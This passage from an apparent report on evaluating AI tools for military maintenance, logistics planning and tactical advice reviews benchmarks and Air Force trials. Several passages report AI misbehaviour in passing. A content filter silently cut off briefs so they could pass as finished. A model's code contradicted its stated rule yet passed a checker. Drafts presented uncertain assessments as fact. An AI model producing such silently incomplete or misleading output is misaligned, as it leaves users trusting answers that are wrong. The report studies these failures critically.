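Ha and colleagues tested their tool on the 961-page Cessna 172 maintenance manual. A language model wrote 400 questions, 100 each on procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications, with reference answers from the manual. Two researchers in aircraft maintenance and two licensed technicians reviewed them. The table shows how often the search found the right page.

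| Type of question | Right page first | Right page in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.50% | 95.00% |
| Diagrams | 47.33% | 84.00% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.50% | 94.50% |
| Specifications | 77.50% | 100% |
| All | 68.95% | 93.37% |

The overall result is good for a search that took about 12 seconds on an ordinary processor, but the model still lacked the right page for about one question in 15, and for about one in 18 questions on cautions. Diagrams did worst because they contain few words to match. The perfect score for specifications rests on 100 questions, so the true miss rate could still be about 3 percent. The questions may also have been easier than real ones, because a model wrote them from the manual's text, while a soldier might type "screen broke" instead of the manual's terms.

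GPT-4.1 used the five pages to answer 100 of the questions, and its answers had an average similarity of 87.20 percent to the reference answers. This score does not measure the share of answers that were correct, which Ha and colleagues did not report.

### Why a similarity score can pass a wrong torque

The measure they used, BERTScore, represents each word as a list of numbers and compares words by how close those lists are:

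recall = average similarity of each word in the reference to its closest match in the answer

precision = average similarity of each word in the answer to its closest match in the reference

The score is the F1 of the two, which combines them as in the study of cockpit displays. Suppose the manual's instruction is "Tighten the wheel nuts to 450 foot-pounds" and the tool's answer is the same sentence with 540. Six of the seven words match perfectly. Even if the software rates the two numbers as only 0.4 alike, precision and recall are both (6 + 0.4)/7, or 0.91. (Real scores differ slightly, because neighboring words affect each other's numbers.)

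In the Cessna study, by contrast, the tool was asked for the torque range of a half-inch steel fitting and correctly gave the manual's range of 450 to 500 inch-pounds. It also said where to find the range in the table, and the answer scored 0.866. The extra words lowered its score more than the wrong number would lower the dangerous answer's score.

*BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, reports that it has difficulty detecting factual errors and that it gave a high score to a translation with Tuesday in place of Monday. *FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, found that the measure can match 4 percent with 40 percent because the two share a digit. A buyer should therefore treat a similarity score as evidence that the answers are on the right topic, and ask separately how many numbers were right.

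### Returning the manual's own words

One way to avoid rewording errors is to copy the answer from the manual instead of having the model write it. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) numbered every word in the retrieved passages of a light aircraft's manual. The model returned only a document label and the positions of the answer's first and last words, and a program copied that passage.

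When the researchers told two open models exactly which text to copy, one picked out the right words 59 percent of the time and the other 76 percent. On 100 maintenance questions, a program rated how well Llama 3.3's answers agreed with their source, from 0 to 1. The answers scored 0.836 when Llama wrote freely and 0.939 when it copied. But a sentence copied from the wrong page also agrees with its source, so this gain overstates the benefit to a mechanic. Giving Llama the right passage every time raised the score for its freely written answers to 0.920, most of the same gain without any copying. Llama's answers were less similar to the reference answers when it copied, but for the reasons above that is weak evidence against copying.

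An answer copied word for word from a manual can still mislead if it leaves out what follows. Signé and colleagues explain their method with an example question about what an aircraft is for. The expected answer is "sporting, recreation and tourist flying", but the manual's sentence goes on to restrict use to visual flying by day. A copied repair step could lose its warning in the same way. Signé and colleagues also note that their system has to copy something even when the passages do not contain the answer.

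Jo's system uses a model only to rank the titles of maintenance tasks. The technician picks a title and reads the procedure in the certified manual, which the model never sees. Jo argues that aviation rules require this, because technicians have to read the certified text even if a model's version would mean the same thing.

On 49,643 artificial queries about Boeing 737 tasks, the right title was among the first five results 91.64 percent of the time, compared with 73.06 percent for keyword search. A much smaller model did almost as well, at 91.02 percent, which matters to units that have to run a tool on their own computers in the field. Jo then had ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline make 197 searches. The right task appeared in the top ten 90.9 percent of the time, and a search took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated from memory that the usual method took them about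 six minutes, or 15 when they were juniors. Because the trial relied on these estimates and used a mock-up of the airline's viewer, the true saving is uncertain, but even a much smaller one would be useful.

Jo's system failed on shorthand such as "l2 ceiling pnl remove" for the task officially titled "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal", and on tasks with nearly identical titles. But it cannot misquote a torque value, and a technician who opens the wrong procedure has a fair chance of noticing.

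For a class 4 use, such as repair steps for brakes or steering, the safest design is to have the model find the passage and show the mechanic the manual's own page, including any warnings that come before the passage. If the tool also writes a short answer, a program can check that every quotation and number in it appears in the current edition. AIAM seems to have moved toward this design, since a feature added during the 2025 test directly displays the manual's work packages for operating equipment. But Chmielewski (2026) reports in *AIAM well underway with capabilities on full display* that the tool can now answer in seconds problems that used to require studying a manual, so testers need to find out what soldiers read before they start a repair.

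### The test set and the pass rules

Two mechanics should write the questions and answers separately, as in the summary test. They should take the wording of the questions from soldiers' tickets, including abbreviations and typing errors. For each question, they should record the vehicle model, current manual edition, page, exact values and any warning that applies. The examples below use the fictional A2 truck from the error-code example.

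| What the question tests | Example | The answer passes only if |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Torque for the wheel nuts | The value, unit and any range match the manual |
| A procedure | Replacing the brake chamber | Every step is there in order, with each warning before its step |
| Equipment version | Part number of the coolant hose, with no truck model given | The tool asks which model, then gives the right part |
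| Superseded edition | Oil change interval, with both editions in the collection | It gives 3,000 miles, from the current edition |
| A table or diagram | A fitting's torque by size and material | It uses the right row and column, or shows the right figure |
| A silent manual | Any of these, after testers remove the page | The tool declines and offers a human expert |

A program can grade the numbers if it treats "450 to 500" and "450–500" as the same and rejects any unit the manual does not use. It should also check what each number refers to, since an answer such as "450 for the front wheels and 540 for the rear" can contain the right number but assign it to the wrong wheels. A mechanic has to grade the procedures. Leaving this to another language model is risky. Signé and colleagues describe a question that their models answered correctly in all six set-ups, but the model grading them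 marked three of the answers as fabricated.

Every row needs its own passing score, because a tool that reads torque tables perfectly may still omit warnings. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate takes 299 tests without a failure for each row, so a test the size of the Cessna study's would be too small for a class 4 use.

The silent-manual questions deserve particular care. AIAM has only a small part of its planned collection, so soldiers may often ask about equipment that it doesn't cover. Suppose a tool finds the right page 93.37 percent of the time, as in the Cessna study, and answers correctly from it 98 percent of the time. If it also answers wrongly whenever the page is missing, its error rate is

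0.9337 × 0.02 + 0.0663 = 0.085

or 8.5 percent. If it declines nine times in ten when the page is missing, the rate falls to 0.9337 × 0.02 + 0.0663 × 0.1, or 2.5 percent. Perfect reading of the right page would only have reduced it to 6.6 percent. Testers should also count how often the tool declines a question that the manual does answer. Escalation is no protection against a confident wrong answer, because neither the tool nor the soldier has a reason to ask for help.

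The test should include follow-up questions. *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26* (Chmielewski, 2026) describes a button in AIAM that opens a temporary chat box for these questions, so that they do not clutter the session history. If a soldier gets a wrong torque value there and the ticket does not record it, the representative who later reads the ticket cannot see what went wrong. The tool should log these answers like any others.

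Testers can compare the items on the draft inspection form with the manual's list for the vehicle and interval. They should also enter a fault in ordinary words and check that the form records it unchanged and still lists it as open.

The mechanics who write the test will probably find mistakes in the manuals. The U.S. Army's *The right to repair* acknowledges that the process for developing manuals does not fit the way the Army now buys equipment, so some mistakes may take a long time to correct. As with work orders, a model should not overwrite a number it predicts is wrong. The office responsible for the manual should attach an approved correction to the passage, and the tool should show both. The test can then include a question about each known mistake and fail any answer that gives only the manual's figure.

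## Testing logistics plans

A logistics plan combines figures from many sources to answer a new question, so a tester cannot look up the correct plan as they could look up a torque value in a manual. However, much of a plan is arithmetic, and ordinary software can calculate the correct numbers. In that respect, a plan is easier to test than a summary.

### What a plan has to get right

The Army is developing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of networks, shared data and applications for its headquarters. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026) gives an example of what a commander might see: "Bravo Company will need resupply in 18 hours", with a suggested location for the fuel. That estimate depends on how much fuel the company has, how fast its vehicles burn it, and whether they keep driving as they do now. Acting on the suggestion requires trucks, an open road and a decision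 about how low the company's fuel may run.

Plans for fuel, ammunition or parts all have these elements, and each rests on assumptions that may be false.

| Element | Question | Typical assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | How much will the unit use? | The usual consumption rate applies to this terrain |
| Stock | How much is available, and where? | Nobody has drawn on it since the last count |
| Transport | What can the trucks carry? | Every truck on the list runs |
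| Timing | When will it arrive? | The road stays open |
| Reserve | What is left if something goes wrong? | A fixed percentage covers the likely delays |

Demand is the hardest of these to know in advance. *NGC2* (Smith, 2026) lists the pace of operations, casualties, battle damage and past consumption as inputs to the Army's planned forecasts. A plan can also get the timing wrong even when every quantity is right. *The Future of Sustainment* (Donahue, 2026) reports that in one exercise the 4th Infantry Division had trouble keeping artillery resupply in pace with the new software that runs its fire missions. Donahue, the Army's logistics chief, also warns in Army Sustainment's *Army Maintenance Modernization* (2026) that planners can no longer count on uncontested supply lines.

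Olsen argues that logistics is a lower-risk place to build trust in AI because its decisions concern supply rather than lethal action. That is fair for a training area, where a truck that runs out of fuel waits for more, so the use is class 1. In combat, the same use is class 4 because a shortage that nobody notices before the column leaves could strand the trucks under fire.

### A fuel plan and six ways to get it wrong

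Suppose a staff officer asks a tool to plan fuel for 60 vehicles on a 10-hour move. Each vehicle burns 8 gallons an hour, a tanker holds 2,500 gallons, and the unit requires a 20 percent reserve.

60 × 8 × 10 = 4,800 gallons

4,800 × 1.2 = 5,760 gallons

5,760 / 2,500 = 2.3, so three tankers

Two full tankers hold 5,000 gallons, 200 more than the move needs. The column burns 480 gallons an hour, so the spare fuel would last 25 minutes, short of the required two-hour reserve.

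| Error in the draft | Fuel planned (gallons) | Tankers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,760 | 3 | Two hours of reserve |
| Reserve left out | 4,800 | 2 | 25 minutes of reserve, if both tankers are full |
| Rate of 30 litres an hour read as 30 gallons | 21,600 | 9 | Six tankers too many, which other units may need |
| Rate of 8 gallons an hour read as 8 litres | 1,522 | 1 | Even a full tanker lasts only about five hours |
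| Rate for an older truck, 6 gallons an hour | 4,320 | 2 | The planned fuel runs out after nine hours |
| Fuel point's stock of 6,000 litres read as gallons | 5,760 | 3 | The fuel point has only 1,585 gallons |
| Fuel point's stock of 6,000 gallons is two days old | 5,760 | 3 | Other units may have taken part of it |

In the joint error code, the missing reserve is an omission, the unit errors are alterations, the older truck's rate is a wrong equipment version, and the old stock figure is an outdated source. Fabrications are usually invented assumptions, such as that a partner nation's fuel station will refuel the column halfway. Invented figures can look as official as real ones. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compares generated engineering documents with an expert's. One generated logistics requirement for an uncrewed vehicle called for at least 336 hours without replenishment, while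 the expert had set a target for operational availability instead. Planners need to know which document such a number came from.

A draft plan can also state a rule correctly in its text but break it in its numbers. For example, it might say "This plan maintains a 20 percent reserve" but order too few tankers to provide one. *ORSMT* (2026) documents a case of this kind, in which a model had to choose numbers of boats, planes, trains and trucks. The model's written rule required at least as many planes as boats, but its code required at least as many boats as planes. The total happened to match the reference answer, and an automatic checker passed the result with full confidence.

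As that case shows, a correct total is weak evidence that the plan is correct. A draft that used 10 gallons an hour and left out the reserve would call for 6,000 gallons and the correct three tankers. Rounding up to whole tankers hides more errors, since any total between 5,001 and 7,500 gallons requires three.

### When the model solves the plan itself

The fuel plan has one calculation and few constraints. Most real plans have many constraints that affect one another, and researchers have measured how well language models handle them. PlanBench, an early benchmark from 2023, tested planning toward fixed goals with predictable actions. Two benchmarks from 2026 are closer to logistics.

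*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 tasks, each with a written scenario and a goal such as minimizing cost. The models had to return a full solution in one turn without using other software. A program checked each constraint separately, and a plan counted as feasible only if it met them all.

| Type of task | Average of six models, feasible plans (%) | GPT-5.2-pro, feasible plans (%) |
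|---|---|---|
| Choosing depots and assigning customers | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Filling orders from stock | 79.2 | 70.0 |
| Routing vehicles | 41.7 | 65.0 |
| Scheduling a project | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Assigning crews to tasks | 0.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2-pro did best overall, and 65 percent of its plans were feasible, meaning they obeyed every rule. Feasible plans came within 4 to 11 percent of the best possible value on average, so the models' main difficulty was obeying all the rules at once. In crew assignment, each rule is easy to satisfy alone, but the rules for coverage, workload and qualifications conflict. Some plans also included entities that the task had not mentioned. The equivalent in a supply plan would be a truck or depot that does not exist.

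*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems, also without tools. GPT-5.5 did best, with 55.9 percent of its schedules feasible, against an average of 15.2 percent. It solved nearly every problem about ordering jobs on machines but only 4 percent of the hardest project schedules, in which tasks share limited resources.

They then wrote 470 of the problems in two ways, once plainly and once with the rules reordered, reworded and moved to a different setting. GPT-5.5's share of feasible schedules fell from 84.0 percent on the plain versions to 61.5 percent on the reworded versions of the same problems. Two staff officers who describe the same convoy in different words could therefore get one feasible plan and one infeasible one. Feasible schedules could also be poor. GPT-5.5's schedules for the plainly worded problems were typically 4.3 percent worse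 than the best known, but a few were so bad that the average gap was 747.1 percent.

Both benchmarks probably understate what a current tool can do, because developers have since released newer models and a tool may let its model run code or think for longer. The scores are still a reason not to accept a complicated plan just because it reads well.

### When the model writes the problem for a solver

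A solver is ordinary software that finds the best values for a set of unknowns while obeying every constraint in its input. A model can write that input instead of the plan. For the fuel example, the input asks for the smallest whole number n that satisfies

2,500 × n ≥ 60 × 8 × 10 × 1.2

and the solver returns 3. If the model leaves out the 1.2, the solver returns 2, which is the correct answer to the wrong problem.

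Errors in the solver's input are common and hard to see. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that on problems made of several linked parts, DeepSeek-V3.2's code gave a feasible solution 91.1 percent of the time, though only 0.5 percent of its formulations were correct. That is an extreme case, but Claude Opus reached only 31.1 percent even with an extra check. The usual remedy is to send the solver's error messages back to the model, but pure coding errors cause only 21 to 31 percent of failures, and the rest produce no error message. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for another planning language. The models' descriptions were mostly valid, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of them had the right meaning.

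In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 6,292 solver problems written by language models. Depending on the model, up to 31.1 percent of answers with the right optimal value encoded the wrong problem. Typical errors included changing "exactly two" to "at most two" and omitting from the code a rule that was in the mathematics. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that missing constraints accounted for 37.3 percent of errors on one benchmark and 20.0 percent on another. A reserve requirement is easy to lose because a plan without one works until something goes wrong.

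These figures are not directly comparable with the scores for direct solving because the problems differ, but they suggest a division of work. For a resupply that a battalion plans every week, a logistics officer can write the solver input once and test it, so that the model only fills in the numbers and explains the result. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) similarly concludes that, in logistics, language models suit text and documents and need other tools for the rest. The newer studies are better support, because that paper used a model from 2023 and relied partly on the model's own description of its abilities.

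A unit has to use a model for problems that nobody has written down before. For these problems, the solver's input needs the same testing as a plan the model wrote directly.

### What military trials have reported

Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) describes Manifest, a platform that Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing. Planners there now query several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days. The command wants to know whether the software can combine the data and compare courses of action by readiness, cost and risk within hours. Users can also ask it questions in a chat window. Tagup, which makes Manifest, says the platform cut purchasing costs for Marine medical logistics by 25 percent with "no compromise to readiness", but has not published how it measured either result.

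A chat window adds another source of error. If the platform calculates that a unit needs 5,760 gallons and the chat answer gives 5,670, the planner may never see the right number. Testers need to compare the chat's figures with the platform's.

Marine aviation is starting its AI work with parts. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* (2026) reports that the service has logged every consumable part for the F-35 fighter and used its prototypes to draft two notional packages of spares. It also planned to give a unit in Arizona a tool that predicts when parts will fail. Lieutenant General William Swan, who heads Marine aviation, said a probability of "90% or so" would be good enough.

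A single probability threshold suits some decisions better than others. If mechanics replace a part only when it is 90 percent likely to fail, about one in ten replacements will be unnecessary, but they will leave in place a part with an 80 percent chance of failing. For a spares package, a planner should compare the harm of lacking a part with the burden of carrying it. A cheap seal whose failure would ground the aircraft is worth packing even if the chance of needing it is 10 percent. If a package needs 20 different parts, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being there, the chance of having them all is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

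The Army has gone furthest with NGC2. Defense One (2026) describes sensors on a tank, a Bradley fighting vehicle and several Strykers that send fuel and ammunition levels directly to the system, which should reduce errors from outdated stock figures. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reports a test with about 8,900 people, including parts of a division's sustainment brigade. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps began receiving the system in September, after two divisions had experimented with it for more than a year. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million in October to build NGC2 applications.

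Olsen writes that early experiments shortened planning only when units' data were timely and reliable. That condition is hard to meet because NGC2's developers also draw on GCSS-Army, according to DefenseScoop, and an audit of a unit's records there can find many late or missing entries. Neither Olsen nor Smith and Donahue say how often forecasts were right, so a unit that receives one of these applications has to measure that itself.

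### Recalculating the plan independently

The simplest check on the fuel plan is a short program that calculates

fuel = vehicles × rate × hours × (1 + reserve)

tankers = fuel / tanker capacity, rounded up

The ratio between the draft's figure and the program's often shows what the error was. A draft with 4,800 gallons is too low by a factor of exactly 1.2, which suggests that it left out the reserve. One with 21,600 gallons is too high by a factor of 3.75, which suggests that it confused litres with gallons. A gallon is 3.785 litres, but the table rounds 8 gallons from 30.3 litres to 30. Using the older truck's rate gives a ratio of 0.75, which is 6 divided by 8.

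The program must take the rate and its unit from the approved consumption table, the vehicle count from the unit's records and the reserve from the commander's order, not from the draft plan. If it copies "30 gallons an hour" from the draft, it will also calculate 21,600 and miss the mistake. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) argues that many defects appear only when a process separate from the one that created them examines the result. A planner should write the program and verify it by hand on a few cases, because a language model working from the same request may misread it in the same way.

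Recalculating a plan with a program does not catch errors in data that the program and the draft both use. If the fuel point's record overstates its stock, both will count fuel that isn't there, and someone has to measure the tank to find the error.

### The test procedure

A logistics plan is easier to test if the tool lists its inputs and assumptions in a table beside the plan. Each row needs a value, a unit, a source and the time of that source. Testers can then examine the plan in four stages and record any stage where it fails, because each stage's failures have a different remedy.

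- Inputs. A program compares every value and unit with the source. *Contract2Plan* (2026), a proposal for building supply plans from contracts, has a useful rule here: a number without evidence may not affect the plan. When two sources conflict and no rule settles the conflict, the question goes to a person.
- Assumptions. Testers withhold something the plan needs, such as the consumption rate of a new vehicle. The tool passes if it asks for the rate or clearly marks an estimate, and fails if it silently supplies one.
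- Arithmetic. The independent program recalculates every total from the correct inputs.
- Feasibility. The program tests each constraint against the numbers and ignores any sentence in the draft about meeting it. It also needs to check arrival times. Two tankers could deliver 5,760 gallons in two trips, and if the fuel point is two hours away, the second load arrives after about six hours. From five hours away it arrives after 15, when the move is over.

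A plan can satisfy every constraint and still be poor. *OptiRepair* (2026) adds checks for orders that swing wildly and for stock levels that make no sense across a supply chain. A logistics officer should read a sample of the plans to look for problems like these, because the constraints don't cover them.

Next, testers change one input at a time and check whether the plan changes accordingly. They can easily calculate the expected answers for the fuel example.

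| Change | Fuel needed (gallons) | Tankers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 vehicles instead of 60 | 4,800 | 2 |
| 14 hours instead of 10 | 8,064 | 4 |
| 25 percent reserve instead of 20 | 6,000 | 3 |
| No vehicles | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel point has 4,000 gallons | 5,760 | 3, with a warning that the fuel point is 1,760 gallons short |

*OptiLoop* (2026) describes a generated supply model with an extra production variable that acted as a free source of goods. The code looked reasonable and ran, but the error showed when the checkers raised the order target and the cost moved in the wrong direction. A repair based only on reading the code left the result 89.9 percent from the best value, while a repair based on the supply model's responses reached the best value.

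In the third row of the table, the fuel changes but the number of tankers does not, so a tester who expects every change to alter the final answer will reject good plans. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, found that a checker of this type flagged 54.9 percent of correct models. Their own tests flag a model only if it responds to a change in a way that no correct model could. For instance, a correct fuel plan never needs more tankers when the capacity of each tanker increases, and it needs no fuel when there are no vehicles. These tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1 percent of the main types of planted error, so a plan that passes them can still be wrong.

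Changing one input cannot expose a consistent unit error. If a plan reads a burn rate of 8 gallons an hour as 8 litres, doubling the rate still doubles the fuel, as it should. Swapping the figures for two similar companies sometimes exposes the error. Suppose Company A has 30 vehicles that each burn 8 gallons an hour and Company B has 30 that each burn 10. Without a reserve, they need 5,400 gallons for 10 hours. A formula that treats only Company B's rate as litres gives 3,193 gallons. Swapping the two companies' figures should leave the total unchanged, but the faulty formula gives 3,634. If the formula misreads both rates, the swap changes nothing, and only recalculating from the source will find the error.

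Software can calculate the correct answers, so a unit can easily generate the 299 cases that must all pass to meet a 1 percent failure limit. Each case should appear in several wordings, with the constraints in different orders, but all versions count as one case, which fails if any version fails. Some cases should come from real orders, since generated text is more regular than what staff officers write.

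Demand forecasts need a different test, because no formula gives the right answer. The battalion can give the tool the records that planners had when they planned each past move, then compare its forecasts with the fuel the vehicles used. The most useful measure is how often fuel use exceeded the forecast plus the reserve. If that happened on two of 40 moves, the reserve was too small 5 percent of the time, and the commander can decide whether to accept that rate or increase the reserve.

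Plans also change after the first draft. Laban and colleagues found that models can lose content over repeated edits, so the tool should rebuild the plan from its inputs whenever an input changes. Testers can make ten changes in a row and compare the final plan with one the tool writes from scratch.

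## Testing tactical advice

Software can check a fuel plan by recalculating it, but tactical advice has no single correct answer to test against. Two competent staffs may recommend different ways to secure the same bridge, and both may be sound. Planners can still agree, at least roughly, on what good advice has to take into account, and they can compare a tool's drafts with those of a human staff.

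The published results look contradictory, and most of the gap seems to come from what each test counted. In a test of twenty language models, the best one got 62 percent of an expert checklist right. In a US Air Force experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's options counted as workable, compared with 48 percent of the options that military personnel produced.

### A checklist for a staff's first step

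*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff reads everything it has received and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The staff works out its tasks, the limits on what it may do, the risks, and the decisions the commander will face. A mistake at this stage affects every course of action that follows.

The benchmark has ten fictional crises set in real places. For each one, planning experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict, and noticing this is part of the test. The model receives the whole packet and writes a brief of at most 3,000 words.

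The experts also wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items, of which 1,100 describe something a good brief contains and 157 describe a specific wrong move. In a scenario about a crisis over Cuba, one item is whether the brief mentions the no-fly zone the president has declared, which can be read directly in one of the documents. A harder item is whether the brief recognizes that protecting civilians now conflicts with the secondary order to plan for regime change, and that the staff has to keep the two apart.

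Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements stated in a single document, 49 percent of those that combined several facts, and 33 percent of those the planner had to infer. They did best on the limits on action (72 percent) and worst on the information the commander would need for coming decisions (31 percent). Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best overall, getting 62 percent of all items right. Longer reasoning made little difference.

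Checking citations is not enough to catch omissions. One paragraph of the Cuba packet lists seven governments that offered help, and a staff would need their names to contact them. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners".

### What the failures were

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the 31,882 failed requirements with a program that searched the grader's explanations for keywords. It classed 60 percent as outright omissions, 8 percent as incomplete and under 2 percent as incorrect or unsupported content, and could not classify 28 percent.

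The low figure for incorrect content does not measure how often models fabricate, because the grader, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6, was given the checklist but not the packets. It could not have detected an invented enemy battalion that no checklist item mentioned. The study is therefore strong evidence that models leave things out, but weak evidence about how often they make things up.

Some of the omissions occurred because the researchers discarded everything after the first 3,000 words. Claude Opus 5 exceeded this limit in 27 of its 30 briefs, and without the limit it rose from third place to first. A commander who wants a short brief would still lose that content, but the model could fix this by putting the most important points first, without needing more knowledge.

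Briefs also contained an average of three to five of the listed wrong moves, about two of them critical. A typical one was presenting a moderate-confidence assessment, such as who was behind an attack, as established fact, which counts as an alteration under the joint error code.

The main score combines both kinds of failure:

score = (weight of requirements met − weight of wrong moves made) / total weight of requirements

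Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on its importance, and each wrong move deducts 5 or 9. If a checklist has requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one wrong move that deducts 9, a brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.574.

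Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that partial credit must not offset the worst wrong moves, but the formula lets a thorough brief earn back most of the penalty. They also report the number of wrong moves separately, which is more useful to someone approving a tool. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 per brief, but came fifth on the overall score.

A content filter, software that halts output it classes as harmful, cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs in mid-sentence, with no message to the user. It cut off all five briefs on one crisis and four of the five on another. The researchers graded the fragments as delivered, which gave the model a score of 0.428. Without them it would have scored 0.510, about level with Claude Opus 5. A user would notice a brief that breaks off on the first page, but could mistake one that lacks only its last two sections for a finished brief.

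### Whether a model can do the grading

To check the grader, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four trained military planners make 190 of the same decisions, 19 on each of ten briefs, also without the packets. The planners agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.42, compared with about 0.78 for the two Navy officers who classified maintenance reports, so planners seem to find it much harder to agree about planning than investigators do about causes. With the model added as a fifth grader, kappa was 0.41. Where the planners had a majority view, the model matched it 78 percent of the time. Grading models from Google and Anthropic were more lenient but ranked the briefs' authors in nearly the same order.

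Agreement was much worse on wrong moves. The planners' majority found a wrong move in about 7 of 42 cases, while the model found one in about 19. Some of the disagreement came from confusion over wording, since a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present. The researchers corrected thirteen items before the main run. But the grader also had to list only the failed items, so any wrong move it did not list, even by oversight, counted as one the brief had made. The true number of wrong moves may well be lower than three to five.

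The study has no human baseline. The planners graded briefs but wrote none, because a single brief takes a planning team a week or more. Nobody knows whether a good staff would get 62 percent or 90 percent of the items right. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because with only ten crises each score has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, enough to swap models with similar scores.

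### The Air Force experiments

The Air Force has a comparison with humans, which MA-Bench lacks. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which companies write software for battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, the tools had to rank the weapons available against a target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that they produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the staff took 16 minutes to produce three. A general on the project said not all of the machine's options were workable and that the faults were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example, a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon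 under cloud cover.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and reports that one correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent. Both accounts can be true, since the staff made mistakes too. But the Air Force did not publish the staff's error rate, so a buyer cannot tell from "on par" how often either was right. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), an airman who took part said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message.

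AI tools can generate solutions faster than a staff can check them. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent are valid, about 90 of every 300 are not, and the staff would have to read them all to find out which.

The third experiment, in September 2025, included personnel from Canada and the UK and covered wider problems, such as moving aircraft whose base was damaged. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool produced options in under a minute, and that 97 percent of them were "viable and tactically valid." The human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the standard. The organizers observed no hallucinations.

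In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the colonel who ran the experiment gave several reasons for caution. The organizers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot some of them. The company with the 97 percent result had cleaned and reformatted all the data for its tool. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

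The 97 percent figure is also the result of the best-performing tool, picked after the event, so luck may have inflated it. The Air Force has not published the other tools' results or how many outputs the organizers checked for hallucinations. If they checked 100 and found none, the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

Later experiments have not filled these gaps. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools that identified objects, matched weapons to them and generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that decisions were faster but that the data were still being analyzed. Accuracy matters more when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 73 percent of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*,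 which covers the most recent experiment, describes runs with and without the tools but gives no accuracy figures.

### Why the results differ

| | MA-Bench | DASH-2 and DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Twenty named language models | Software by six unnamed companies and an Air Force team |
| Task | Analyze a long, partly contradictory packet | Propose options for a defined problem |
| Material | Published in full | Described in general terms |
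| What counted | Everything a good brief should contain | Whether each proposed option would work |
| Scoring | Published checklists and verdicts | No published criteria or judges |
| Human comparison | None | Yes, under time pressure |

The DASH experiments did not penalize a tool for missing an option. A tool that proposed ten workable ways to strike a target scored 100 percent, even if leaving the target alone was the better course. MA-Bench does penalize such omissions. In the Air Force's own model of how to develop a plan, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps and comes after mission analysis. A tool could therefore do well in DASH even if its options addressed the wrong problem.

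The tools may also have been different kinds of software. The Air Force has not published which of them used language models, and a correction to "a single algorithm" could equally describe conventional software. A unit that wants to ask a chatbot about a tactical situation will learn more from MA-Bench. DASH is a closer match for a unit buying a narrow tool that ranks weapons from a clean database, but that unit still needs to see the scoring rules before using the results.

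### Invented rules and refused requests

A workable course of action can still be unlawful. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticizes evaluations of military tools for judging them mainly by tactical success. It warns that a tool rewarded only for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat old mistakes of attrition warfare.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the US military's legal and ethical rules. Its 519 multiple-choice questions were based on passages from the law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force) and the military ethics regulation. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked them. Average accuracy among the 21 models tested ranged from 81 to 95 percent, with weaker results on the treatment of detainees and on moral judgment.

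A high score on this test is easier to get than it looks, because the right rule is always one of three listed options and guessing earns 33 percent. In a real planning task, nobody lists the rules that might apply, and the model has to identify the relevant facts itself, such as a hospital next to the objective.

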